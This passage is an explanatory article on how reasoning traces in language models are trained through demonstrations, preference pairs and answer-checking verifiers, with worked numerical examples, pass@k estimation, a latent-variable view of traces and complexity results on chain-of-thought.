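# Training language models on reasoning traces with demonstrations, preference rankings and verifier rewards

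## What a reasoning trace is and how it can be trained

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. The trace can be two lines of arithmetic or many thousands of words of attempts and corrections, and the model produces it just as it produces any other text. Because the trace is part of the model's input when it writes the answer, developers try to improve answers by improving traces. They can give the model worked solutions to imitate, show it pairs of solutions with the better one marked, or let it write its own solutions and reward the ones whose answers pass a check.

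### A trace for one problem

Take the sum 29 + 57. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, used it to illustrate what they called a scratchpad: the long addition of primary school, written out as text between the problem and the answer. In ordinary words it comes to this, with the letters that later formulas use for each part:

| Part | Symbol | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | x | 29 + 57 |
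| Trace | z | 9 + 7 = 16, so write 6 and carry 1. 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, so write 8. |
| Answer | y | 86 |

A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation in each pass. Nye and colleagues suggested that this partly explains why the models of the time failed at long sums. A model that has to answer at once gets a single pass. With a scratchpad, it gets another pass for each piece of working it writes, and it can look back at earlier steps, such as a carry. They trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on sums of nine and ten. Models without scratchpads failed completely on the longer sums, while models with scratchpads did better as their size increased. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, found a similar gap on GSM8K, a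 collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out a solution first, and 5.2% when it was trained to give only the answer.

Extra computation does not fully explain why traces help. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) had models print a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed before answering. The models scored about the same as they did with no trace, and also about the same when the reasoning came after the answer. Written reasoning can also lower accuracy. The smaller models in the same study wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored below their own direct answers. When Nye and colleagues had only 374 programming tasks to train on, their scratchpad model correctly predicted the output of 5% of programs, against 10%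 for a model that answered directly. A trace helps when the model writes it well, which takes either a capable model or suitable training.

### How a model produces text and learns from it

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Because of this random choice, called sampling, the same problem can produce a different trace each time. A setting called temperature controls how spread out the probabilities are. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely token.

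Seen this way, as a probability distribution over traces and answers, the model under training goes by the name of policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. One sampled trace with its answer is a rollout. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so practitioners add logarithms instead. For a response $o$ with tokens $o_1, \dots, o_T$, trace and answer together, the log-probability is

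$$\log \pi_\theta(o \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid x, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}).$$

Four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 have a joint probability of 0.324 and a log-probability of about −1.13. A trace of 1,000 tokens with probability 0.99 each has a log-probability of about −10, or a chance of roughly 1 in 23,000. Even when each token is nearly certain, a model will therefore almost never write the same long trace twice.

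A language model learns through gradient steps. Each step calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower a chosen quantity, such as the log-probability of a given text, and then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that raises it. Suppose that after "write 6" the model gives probability 0.5 to "and carry 1" and 0.5 to ending the sentence, and treat the two raw scores behind those probabilities as the only parameters. The gradient of the log-probability of "and carry 1" is 0.5 for its own score and −0.5 for the other score. With a step size of 0.4, the scores move by 0.2 and −0.2, and the probability of "and carry 1" rises from 0.50 to about 0.60. The probability of ending the sentence falls to about 0.40, because the two probabilities must sum to one.

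Training with demonstrations, preferences and checkers all uses steps of this kind. The three methods differ in who or what wrote the text used in the step, and in what determines whether its probability should go up or down.

### A written solution to copy

A demonstration is a trace and answer that the model learns to reproduce token by token through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) represents each training example as a triplet $(x, z^\star, y^\star)$ of a question, an expert trace and an answer. Training maximizes $\log \pi_\theta(z^\star, y^\star \mid x)$. For 29 + 57, that means raising the probability of every token in the table above.

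Training on demonstrations requires written solutions. Wei and colleagues proposed putting a few worked examples in the prompt instead of training the model, partly because large sets of good written reasoning were expensive to produce. The cost has since fallen a great deal because models now do most of the writing. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook its author still updates, that stronger models produce better solutions than most human writers can at scale, except on some of the hardest problems. OpenThoughts 3, a public set of model-written traces, contains more than a million examples and some 10 billion tokens.

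A demonstration specifies every token but does not indicate which ones matter, and training gives the word "so" the same weight as the carry. It also gives no credit to other good methods, such as turning the sum into 30 + 56, and training can shift probability away from these to the method shown. A clean solution contains no mistakes, so the model gets no practice in recovering from one. Lambert describes the more general problem that the model trains on openings somebody else wrote but has to continue its own at test time.

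### Two solutions to compare

A second attempt at the sum might omit the carry: 9 + 7 = 16, write 6; 2 + 5 = 7; answer 76. This attempt and the correct solution, labeled as the better of the two, form a preference pair. Training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one.

Judging a response is easier than writing one, which Lambert calls one of the core intuitions behind preference data. This holds for both human and machine judges. By Lambert's figures, a single human judgment in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgment from a leading model costs less than a cent. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs around 500,000 dollars. Arithmetic problems don't need a judge, because a program can pair a response that reached the correct answer, 86, with one that did not.

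A preference label compares responses, so the preferred one may still be wrong. For example, an annotator could reasonably prefer 76 to 716, the result of writing 7 and 16 side by side, even though both are wrong. The label also doesn't show where the mistake is or, in its usual yes-or-no form, how bad it is. Annotators also have biases, such as a liking for long answers, which the model can learn.

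### A checker that reads only the answer

The third signal comes from a program that extracts the final answer from a rollout, compares it with 86, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so it needs no written solution or judge. Such a program is called a verifier. For code, the verifier can be a set of tests that the generated code must pass. Training on a verifier's scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert summarizes the training as a cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions, taking gradient steps toward the correct ones, and repeating, often with the same questions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, attributes the method's rise to this kind of automatic check, which meant that reinforcement learning on language models no longer depended on subjective preference labels.

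A single check costs almost nothing compared with making problems worth checking and generating the rollouts. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered views from 18 people at AI laboratories and the startups that supply them. A task with its grader usually cost 200 to 2,000 dollars. Mathematics tasks were among the easier ones to make, since they need only a question and a known answer. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate that training uses about 2,400 dollars of computing per task, more than most tasks cost to make.

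The checker tests only the final answer. Suppose a third attempt goes 20 + 50 = 70; 9 + 7 = 15; 70 + 15 = 86. Its two slips cancel, so it gets the same full point as the correct working. A careful annotator would have distinguished the two. *Native Reasoning Models* describes the method as reinforcing any trace that yields a correct answer.

How often this happens depends on the model and the task. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces with correct answers from one large model and found that 2 had reached the answer by coincidence. That rate is low, but the model had not been trained against a checker. A reward that depends only on the answer does not penalize such coincidences, and *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) reports that training with this kind of reward can raise answer accuracy while the traces become less accurate or less complete. Its experiments are in chess, where an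 engine can also verify the intermediate claims, which is possible in few other subjects.

The model also learns nothing from a problem when the checker gives every attempt the same score, whether all fail or all succeed, because training relies on differences between the scores.

### Pass rates, and distance between models

The chance that one rollout solves a given problem is the pass rate, $p$. The chance that at least one of $k$ independent rollouts does so is pass@k:

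$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

A pass rate of 10% gives a pass@10 of about 65%. In practice $p$ is unknown, and putting an observed rate into this formula gives results that are too low on average. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the measure in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), therefore estimate it by counting. From $n$ rollouts with $c$ correct, they compute the chance that a random choice of $k$ contains at least one success:

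$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If 2 of 10 rollouts are correct, there are 252 ways to choose five rollouts, and 56 of those contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78, whereas the first formula would have given 0.67. The rollouts must be independent draws from the model on the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) finds that evaluators violate this condition when they count the test cases of a single program as separate attempts.

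Pass rate and pass@k can move in opposite directions. When Cobbe and colleagues trained their 6-billion-parameter model on the same solutions up to 100 times, its success rate with one guess kept improving, but its success rate with 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then fell. The model had become overconfident, and its guesses covered fewer of the possible solutions.

The KL divergence of one model from another is how much more log-probability the first gives a text than the second does, averaged over texts sampled from the first. Developers use it to measure how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before the training began. Training is on-policy when its text comes from the current policy, and off-policy otherwise. Human-written demonstrations are off-policy, while rollouts that go to a verifier are on-policy if developers train the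 model on them before it has changed. Usage is looser in preference training, where Lambert notes that responses from the same family of models also count as on-policy.

### From scratchpads to reasoning models

In 2021, researchers used scratchpads and human-written GSM8K solutions as demonstrations to train models to produce traces. In January 2022, Wei and colleagues showed that a large enough model could produce them without such training. With eight worked examples in the prompt, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM beat the best earlier result on GSM8K. Researchers later returned to fine-tuning to train models to produce traces by default, as the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Preference training was adopted through work on chat models. OpenAI's InstructGPT, in March 2022, combined human demonstrations with reinforcement learning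 against a model of human comparisons, and the approach spread after ChatGPT's success at the end of that year.

From 2022, several groups trained models on a small scale by rewarding correct answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely known model to rely on this method. It was trained on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone could download, and most of the industry adopted the same kind of training. By October 2026, according to Raschka (2026) in *Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up*, almost all current language models either were reasoning models or offered a reasoning mode. Developers now also mix reasoning traces into the text a model reads before fine-tuning begins, and Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, doubts that any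 base model with little ability to reason in steps still exists. This early exposure makes it harder to distinguish what a model learned in a later stage of training from what it could already do.

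## The reasoning trace as a latent program that produces the answer

Most collections of practice problems contain questions and answers but no working. The trace that leads from one to the other is then a latent variable, the statistical term for something that shapes the data without appearing in them. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, describe a reasoning model in these terms. The model samples a trace $z$ for the problem $x$ and then gives an answer $y$, so the probability of an answer is a sum over every trace that could lead to it:

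$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid z, x).$$

Statisticians call this sum the marginal likelihood. In each term, the first factor is the policy's probability of writing the trace, and the second is the probability of the answer given the trace, which Phan and colleagues usually take to be 1 or 0. For example, a trace that ends with "The answer is (a)" gives only (a). The trace thus resembles a small program that the policy samples and that yields an answer when run to the end.

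Suppose that a model has only four ways of working out 29 + 57, with these invented probabilities:

| Trace | Working | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, sound | 9 + 7 = 16, write 6, carry 1; 2 + 5 + 1 = 8 | 86 | 0.10 |
| B, flawed | 20 + 50 = 70; 9 + 7 = 15; 70 + 15 = 86 | 86 | 0.05 |
| C, wrong | 9 + 7 = 16, write 6; 2 + 5 = 7 | 76 | 0.60 |
| D, wrong | 9 + 7 = 16; 2 + 5 = 7; write 7 and 16 side by side | 716 | 0.25 |

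The marginal likelihood of 86 is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, which is also the pass rate. The most probable answer is 76. Self-consistency, a common technique, samples many traces and returns the most frequent answer. Phan and colleagues interpret this as an estimate of the answer with the highest marginal likelihood. In this example, self-consistency would almost always return 76.

Nobody can compute the sum exactly for a real model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens. Developers instead estimate it by sampling rollouts and calculating the share that reach the right answer.

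### Which traces a correct answer supports

Once the right answer is known, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each trace that might have produced it:

$$p_\theta(z \mid x, y) = \frac{p_\theta(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid z, x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

This is the posterior over traces. For the answer 86, A has probability 0.10/0.15, or 2/3, B has probability 1/3, and C and D have probability zero.

The posterior also determines how to make the right answer more likely. Let $\nabla$ stand for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so

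$$\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_z p(y \mid z, x)\, \nabla p_\theta(z \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

By the same rule, $\nabla p_\theta(z \mid x)$ equals $p_\theta(z \mid x)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(z \mid x)$. Substituting this turns the fraction into the posterior:

$$\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_z p_\theta(z \mid x, y)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(z \mid x).$$

Phan and colleagues build their training method on this identity. Raising the probability of a right answer amounts to training on every trace that reaches it as a demonstration, weighted by the trace's posterior probability. The identity assumes that $p(y \mid z, x)$ does not depend on the parameters, which holds, for example, when a fixed program reads the answer from the trace. If the model generates the answer as text after the trace, the average also includes the gradient of $\log p_\theta(y \mid z, x)$.

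In the example, A counts twice as much as B only because the model was already twice as likely to write A. If the model had been more likely to write the flawed trace, that trace would have received the larger weight.

Sampling from the posterior is difficult because a model writes from left to right. As Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) explain in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, scoring a complete trace together with its answer is easy, but to choose the first word correctly, the model would have to know how often each possible opening ends in 86. The simplest solution is to sample traces as usual and keep those that pass the check. This takes about seven attempts for each trace kept at a pass rate of 0.15, and about 10,000 at a pass rate of 1 in 10,000.

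### Three training signals and the same four traces

A demonstration, a ranking and an answer check change the four probabilities in different ways. We can compare them by giving each trace a raw score and treating the scores as the model's only parameters. When training raises the log-probability of one trace, the gradient for that trace's score is 1 minus its probability, and the gradient for each other trace's score is the negative of that other trace's probability.

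A demonstration of A therefore changes the scores of A, B, C and D in proportion to +0.90, −0.05, −0.60 and −0.25. For a ranking of A over B, the usual loss for preference pairs starts with +0.5 for A, −0.5 for B and nothing for the others, if its strength setting is 1. For the answer check, the gradient identity averages the gradients for A and B with weights 2/3 and 1/3, which gives +0.57, +0.28, −0.60 and −0.25. One step of size 1 has these effects:

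| | Start | Demonstration of A | Ranking of A over B | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sound | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| B, flawed | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| C, wrong | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| D, wrong | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Pass rate | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Ratio of A to B | 2.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The demonstration raises the pass rate most, but someone has to supply trace A. The ranking mainly moves probability from B to A and hardly affects the pass rate, because both traces were right. Ranking A over C would have raised the pass rate to 0.26. It would also have raised the probability of D to 0.30, since the probability taken from C goes to all the other traces.

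The answer check more than doubles the pass rate, but it also makes the flawed trace, B, more common because B passes the check. The ratio of A to B rises a little only because a step on raw scores favors traces that are already likely.

In a real network the traces share parameters, so a step that raises A also affects traces that resemble it.

### The balance between reward and a reference model

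Developers often limit how far this kind of training can move the policy. They subtract a penalty from the average reward, equal to a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the policy from a reference model:

$$\sum_z p(z)\, r(z) - \beta \sum_z p(z) \log \frac{p(z)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z)}.$$

Here $r(z)$ is the reward for trace $z$. The best possible policy has a simple form:

$$p^*(z) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{ref}}(z)\, e^{r(z)/\beta},$$

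where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute $p^*$ into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $p$ from $p^*$. The first part is fixed. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $p$ equals $p^*$.

With $\beta = 1$, a reward of 1 for the right answer and the original probabilities as the reference, the probabilities of A and B are each multiplied by $e$, about 2.718. The four weights become 0.272, 0.136, 0.60 and 0.25, which sum to 1.258. Dividing by this sum gives 0.216 for A, 0.108 for B, 0.477 for C and 0.199 for D. The combined probability of the right traces rises from 0.15 to about 0.32, and the ratio of A to B stays at exactly 2 to 1. Traces with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model, even with a smaller penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, the right traces have a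 combined probability above 0.999, and the probabilities of A and B approach their posterior values of 2/3 and 1/3.

Hu and colleagues show the same persistence in an actual model. When they prompted the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J for a random integer from 0 to 100, it strongly favored some numbers. After reinforcement learning that rewarded valid numbers, nearly all of its outputs were valid, but the distribution was still highly skewed. Every valid number earned the same reward, so the average gradient did not favor any of them over the others. They obtained an almost uniform distribution only with a different objective, which makes the probability of each output proportional to its reward.

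### Written tokens as extra serial steps

Complexity theory strengthens the comparison with programs. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if it answers immediately, it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the problem is. Earlier work showed that such models, with realistic limits on numerical precision, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length.

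Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how this limit changes with the length of the trace:

| Trace length for an input of $n$ tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| No trace | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Only problems solvable with memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| Proportional to $n$ | At least everything a finite-state machine can recognize |
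| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only which of a few states it is in. Long addition works this way, with the carry as the state. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the transformer writes each new state as a token. It computes the next state from the last one and the matching input symbol, which it looks up through attention, the mechanism that retrieves information from earlier positions.

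The method also extends to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer with an unlimited tape. Each token records what one machine step changed, and attention reconstructs the part of the tape the machine needs to read. A computation of $t$ steps takes $t$ tokens, plus those needed to print the result.

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) proves a similar theorem for systems of $m$ linear equations in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime. For any fixed depth and any polynomial limit on width, there is some $m$ for which no transformer within those limits can solve every system by answering directly. But a transformer with four layers and five attention heads per layer, whose size does not grow with $m$, can write out a correct step-by-step solution for every input.

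*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) considers models that store numbers with a fixed count of digits, as real models do. Without a trace, these models cannot even tell whether the number of ones in a long string is odd. With $T$ written steps, they can compute anything that a Boolean circuit with $T$ gates can. The proof uses one token per gate. The model looks up the gate's two inputs, computes its output and writes it down, which makes the value available to the first layer of the next pass. Each token needs only a shallow computation, however deep the circuit is.

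Li and colleagues also explain why very short traces add little. There are $2^T$ possible traces of $T$ yes-or-no tokens. When $T$ grows only as fast as $\log n$, that number is polynomial in $n$, so a parallel circuit can try them all at once.

They tested the theory by training small transformers to combine a sequence of permutations of five objects. Models without a trace mostly scored about 20%, the rate for guessing one of five objects, while models that wrote out the partial results solved the task. The theory also fits Wei and colleagues' finding that rows of dots did not help, because identical dots carry no intermediate results from one pass to the next.

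Most of these separations rest on unproven conjectures, for example that TC⁰ does not contain every problem a finite-state machine can solve. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves without such an assumption that a trace can help. For any fixed number of layers $L$, it constructs a task that requires applying functions one after another. A one-layer model with a trace can solve this task with very few parameters, while an $L$-layer model without a trace needs a number of parameters that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

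Turing machines model ordinary software inefficiently because they have to move along the tape to reach each memory cell. A reasoning trace that simulates one can therefore need about $t^2$ tokens to run a textbook algorithm of $t$ steps. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, reduce this to about $t \log^2 t$ when $t$ is at least as large as the input. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would then take about 400 million tokens rather than a trillion. Their transformer has to become somewhat wider as the problem grows.

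These theorems all show that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not find them. Their constructions also use slightly modified forms of attention and normalization. In the proofs, the network's weights hold the instructions, while the trace holds the intermediate values. In this respect, *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) has a title that describes the trace more exactly than calling the whole trace a program does.

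### Traces as probabilistic programs

In *CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs*, Richardson, Feng and colleagues (2026) translate the text of a reasoning trace into an actual program. Their language, Copper, is for probabilistic programs, which are programs that can make random choices. Each reasoning step becomes a weighted coin flip that either succeeds or fails. If a step depends on earlier ones, an if-statement requires those to have succeeded. The program returns the answer, or an error if any step fails.

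One of their examples asks whether the members of The Police, the rock band, could perform lawful arrests. The trace has three steps:

1. The members of The Police were musicians (0.86).
2. Only law enforcement officers perform lawful arrests (0.96).
3. Based on this, the answer is no (0.53, and dependent on both earlier steps).

The program returns "no" with probability 0.86 × 0.96 × 0.53, or about 0.4376. It can fail at any of the three steps, with a total probability of 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.04 + 0.86 × 0.96 × 0.47, or about 0.5624. Copper can also calculate how much each step matters. A small increase in the third step's probability raises the result by 0.83 times as much, compared with 0.51 for the first and 0.46 for the second. If an analyst fixes step 2 as true, the result rises to 0.86 × 0.53, or about 0.456.

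The meaning of these probabilities depends on the numbers supplied. The ones above measure how readily the model wrote each step, and a model can readily write something false, so 0.5624 is not the chance that "no" is wrong. When Richardson and colleagues used the model's stated confidence in each step (0.7, 0.9 and 0.8), the probability of "no" became 0.504.

If the numbers are the model's exact probabilities for the text of each step, the program's chance of finishing without an error equals the probability of the whole trace. If a program chooses among several traces with the same answer, their probabilities add up to part of that answer's marginal likelihood. For A and B, this is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. The program must treat the traces as mutually exclusive because a rollout contains only one. Treating A and B as independent would give 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.145.

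Translating traces into programs also exposed a problem with using raw likelihood to judge them. Richardson and colleagues asked a Llama model with 70 billion parameters whether a sea kayak would fit into a normal car, and had it argue both sides. The argument for "no" had three steps, which scored 0.839, 0.99 and 0.951. The argument for "yes" had two, which scored 0.921 and 0.92. The average score is slightly higher for "no", but multiplying the scores gives 0.79 for "no" and 0.85 for "yes". Each additional step multiplies the total by a number below one, so a longer argument can get a lower total even when its steps score higher on average.

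Richardson and colleagues give the exact condition. Let two traces have $n_1$ and $n_2$ steps and average log-likelihoods $\bar\ell_1$ and $\bar\ell_2$, with the first trace better on average. Raw likelihood still prefers the first trace only if

$$\frac{n_1}{n_2} < \frac{|\bar\ell_2|}{|\bar\ell_1|}.$$

In the kayak example, the right-hand side is about 1.05, while the "no" argument is 1.5 times as long as the other. Copper therefore lets users combine step scores in other ways, such as averaging. A developer who selects training traces by raw likelihood would similarly favor short ones, whether or not they are sound.

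### Where the comparison with programs fails

A programming language's definition fixes what each line of code does, but no definition fixes the effect of the words "carry 1" in a reasoning trace. They affect the answer only through the network that processes them, and their effect may differ in another network or in the same one after more training. Statements in Copper have exact meanings, but someone still has to decide which sentences count as steps and which depend on which.

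The last line of Trace B is 70 + 15. A computer that executed this line would return 85, but the language model wrote 86, so it did not get 86 by executing the line.

The second factor of the marginal likelihood, $p(y \mid z, x)$, depends on the problem as well as the trace, so a model can compute the answer from the problem in its layers and write an unrelated trace. In the extreme case, $p(y \mid z, x)$ is the same for every trace, and the posterior over traces equals the policy's original distribution. The average gradient for the traces is then zero, so rewarding right answers does not favor any trace over another.

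Having a program read the answer from the end of the trace does not rule this out, because the model may write the last line without using the earlier ones. Phan and colleagues observed this when they trained a model to write traces while showing it the correct answer. The model often reasoned much as before, including making errors, and then copied in the correct answer.

Whether a model can reach the answer without its reasoning trace depends on the task. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that written reasoning helped three models on mathematics but made almost no difference on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, or on ARC, a set of school science questions. Models can often answer questions like these without the trace, though an average effect near zero doesn't show whether the trace mattered on any one question.

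When a task needs more serial steps than the model can perform in a single pass, the trace is less likely to be irrelevant to the answer. If the model could compute every token of the trace from the problem alone, a fixed-depth circuit could compute them all at once, and the trace would add no computational power. A trace that makes such a task solvable must therefore contain tokens that depend on earlier ones, but these tokens need not be readable or describe the computation faithfully. To find out whether a particular trace determined its answer, researchers have to change the trace and see whether the answer changes.

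### Latent traces and reasoning in hidden vectors

Many recent papers use "latent reasoning" in a different sense, for models that do not write their intermediate steps as words. *ReGuLaR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example called Coconut, which feeds the vector from the network's last layer back in as the next input. A chain of these hidden vectors is unreadable even to someone who has it, whereas a trace that is latent in the statistical sense is missing from the training data but can be read by anyone once the model has sampled it.

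Both the gradient identity and reinforcement learning need the gradient of the trace's log-probability, which for written text comes from the token probabilities. Hidden vectors bypass the vocabulary, so they have no such probabilities. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a substitute. The method runs each step several times with parts of the network randomly switched off, fits a normal distribution to the resulting vectors, and uses that distribution to score the vector the model actually produced. This raised pass@8 and pass@16 in all 12 combinations of model and test tried, by up to 12 percentage points.

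Researchers disagree about how well hidden-vector reasoning works. Wang et al. write that existing methods often perform much worse than written traces, while You et al. say recent methods match or surpass written traces. You et al. experimented mostly on grade-school arithmetic, with models of about 1 billion parameters or fewer. In one comparison on GSM8K, their method used 75% fewer reasoning steps than a model fine-tuned on written traces and scored about one percentage point higher.

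## Fine-tuning on demonstrations from a stronger model

The usual way to obtain demonstrations is to sample them from a stronger model, the teacher, and train a weaker model, the student, to reproduce them. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, followed a typical procedure:

1. They took mathematics problems from a public collection.
2. They sampled several traces for each problem from Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters.
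3. They ran an answer checker and kept only traces with correct answers.
4. They set a maximum response length of 16,384 tokens. The finished set had 20,480 examples.
5. They trained several base models on this set for eight epochs, or complete passes through the data. With 256 examples per gradient step, this took 640 steps.

Their 14-billion-parameter student improved from 14.7% to 66.0% on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. On MATH500, a set of 500 mostly easier competition problems, it improved from 77.8% to 95.1%.

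### The loss and what it copies

For a response $o$ with $T$ tokens, the loss is the response's log-probability with the sign reversed, known as the negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid x, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}).$$

The sum covers only the response, so the student reads the problem $x$ but is not trained to write it. This is called masking the prompt. Some developers also divide the sum by $T$, as in *LARK* (2026), so that traces count equally regardless of length. Each token in a 10,000-token trace then counts a tenth as much as a token in a 1,000-token trace. Without the division, the longer trace would have ten times the weight of the shorter one.

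The loss does not depend on whether a line is true, so training teaches the student a wrong line in a trace with a right answer just as it does a correct one. It may even push harder on the wrong line. Trace B in the addition example contains "9 + 7 = 15". Suppose the student gives "16" a probability of 0.97 at that point and "15" a probability of 0.02, and treat each number as one token. By the same gradient rule as for whole traces, the demonstration pushes "15" up with a strength of 1 − 0.02, or 0.98. A correct trace would push "16" up with a strength of only 0.03, because its probability is already high. A single error does little damage if many other traces show the right sum, but the student will learn a mistake that the teacher makes regularly.

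Answer checkers miss faulty steps that still lead to the correct answer. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a student must choose English and three of five other courses, including at least one of the two mathematics courses. The teacher model split the possible programs into three cases and counted three options in each, for a correct total of 9. In two of the cases, it chose one course from History, Art and Latin when the program needed two. The total was still correct because there are three ways to choose either one or two courses from three. Chandra and colleagues read ten of this teacher's traces with correct answers and judged four to be fundamentally flawed.

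### Choosing problems and a teacher

In early 2025, the s1 and LIMO projects showed that a small, carefully selected set of traces could be enough to train a strong reasoning model. The s1 set had 1,000 examples, selected for difficulty, diversity and quality. The OpenThoughts team then built much larger sets. Curators of such sets often generate a large pool of traces, then use other language models to grade the difficulty of the problems and sort them by topic. Later researchers still selected for difficulty and diversity but looked for ways to measure them with less compute.

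Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, measure difficulty from the first 100 tokens of a trace, where the teacher typically restates the problem. They add random noise $\xi$ to the student's original parameters $\theta_0$ and compute the loss on these tokens:

$$d = -\sum_{t=1}^{100} \log \pi_{\theta_0 + \lambda \xi}(o_t \mid x, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}).$$

The noise level $\lambda$is chosen so that the loss is two to three times its original value. The loss is low for easy and hard problems alike until noise is added, which raises it more on hard problems. The loss with noise also matches difficulty grades from another language model better than trace length does.

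After discarding the easier problems, the method computes the loss on the first 1,000 tokens of each trace under several altered versions of the student. Traces with similar losses across these versions should have similar effects in training, so the method groups them and samples from every group. Within each group, it gives priority to the traces whose loss rises most as the alterations get larger.

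This method selected 1,000 examples from a pool of 23,493 medical questions. Training on them raised accuracy over the next-best selection by 1.1 percentage points for a Qwen student and 1.7 for a Llama student. The difficulty filter contributed only part of the benefit. The complete method averaged 57.7% accuracy, and removing its components one after another lowered this by 1.2 points for the preference within groups, 1.2 for the grouping, 0.3 for the extra weight on harder sources and 0.9 for the difficulty filter.

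The method requires complete traces and a model already fine-tuned on them, which limits how much computation it saves. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, avoid most of this computation. The teacher generates 100 tokens for every problem, 1,000 for those that pass the difficulty filter, and complete traces only for the final selection. A short training run on a few examples replaces the full fine-tuning. With 5,000 traces, their student matched one trained on the 89,000 mathematics traces of an earlier OpenThoughts set, and with 7,500 it scored 2.5 points higher. However, the two sets came from different teachers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing better problems.

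A teacher that works well for one student may work poorly for another. *From Weeks to Hours* proposes having each candidate teacher rephrase the same problems in up to 100 tokens and choosing the one whose wording has the lowest loss under the unaltered student. This is compatible with preferring high loss when selecting problems, because the aim is to find hard problems in familiar wording. Differences in loss mostly reflect the problems when the teacher is fixed, but they reflect the teachers' language when every teacher rephrases the same problems.

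*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) tests a different score, the rank-surprisal ratio, which relates how highly the student ranks a trace's tokens to how low a probability it assigns them. When teachers were chosen by this score, using only 200 sample traces from each of six candidates, their students performed nearly as well on average as students of the teachers that turned out to be best.

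### Right answers and familiar wording

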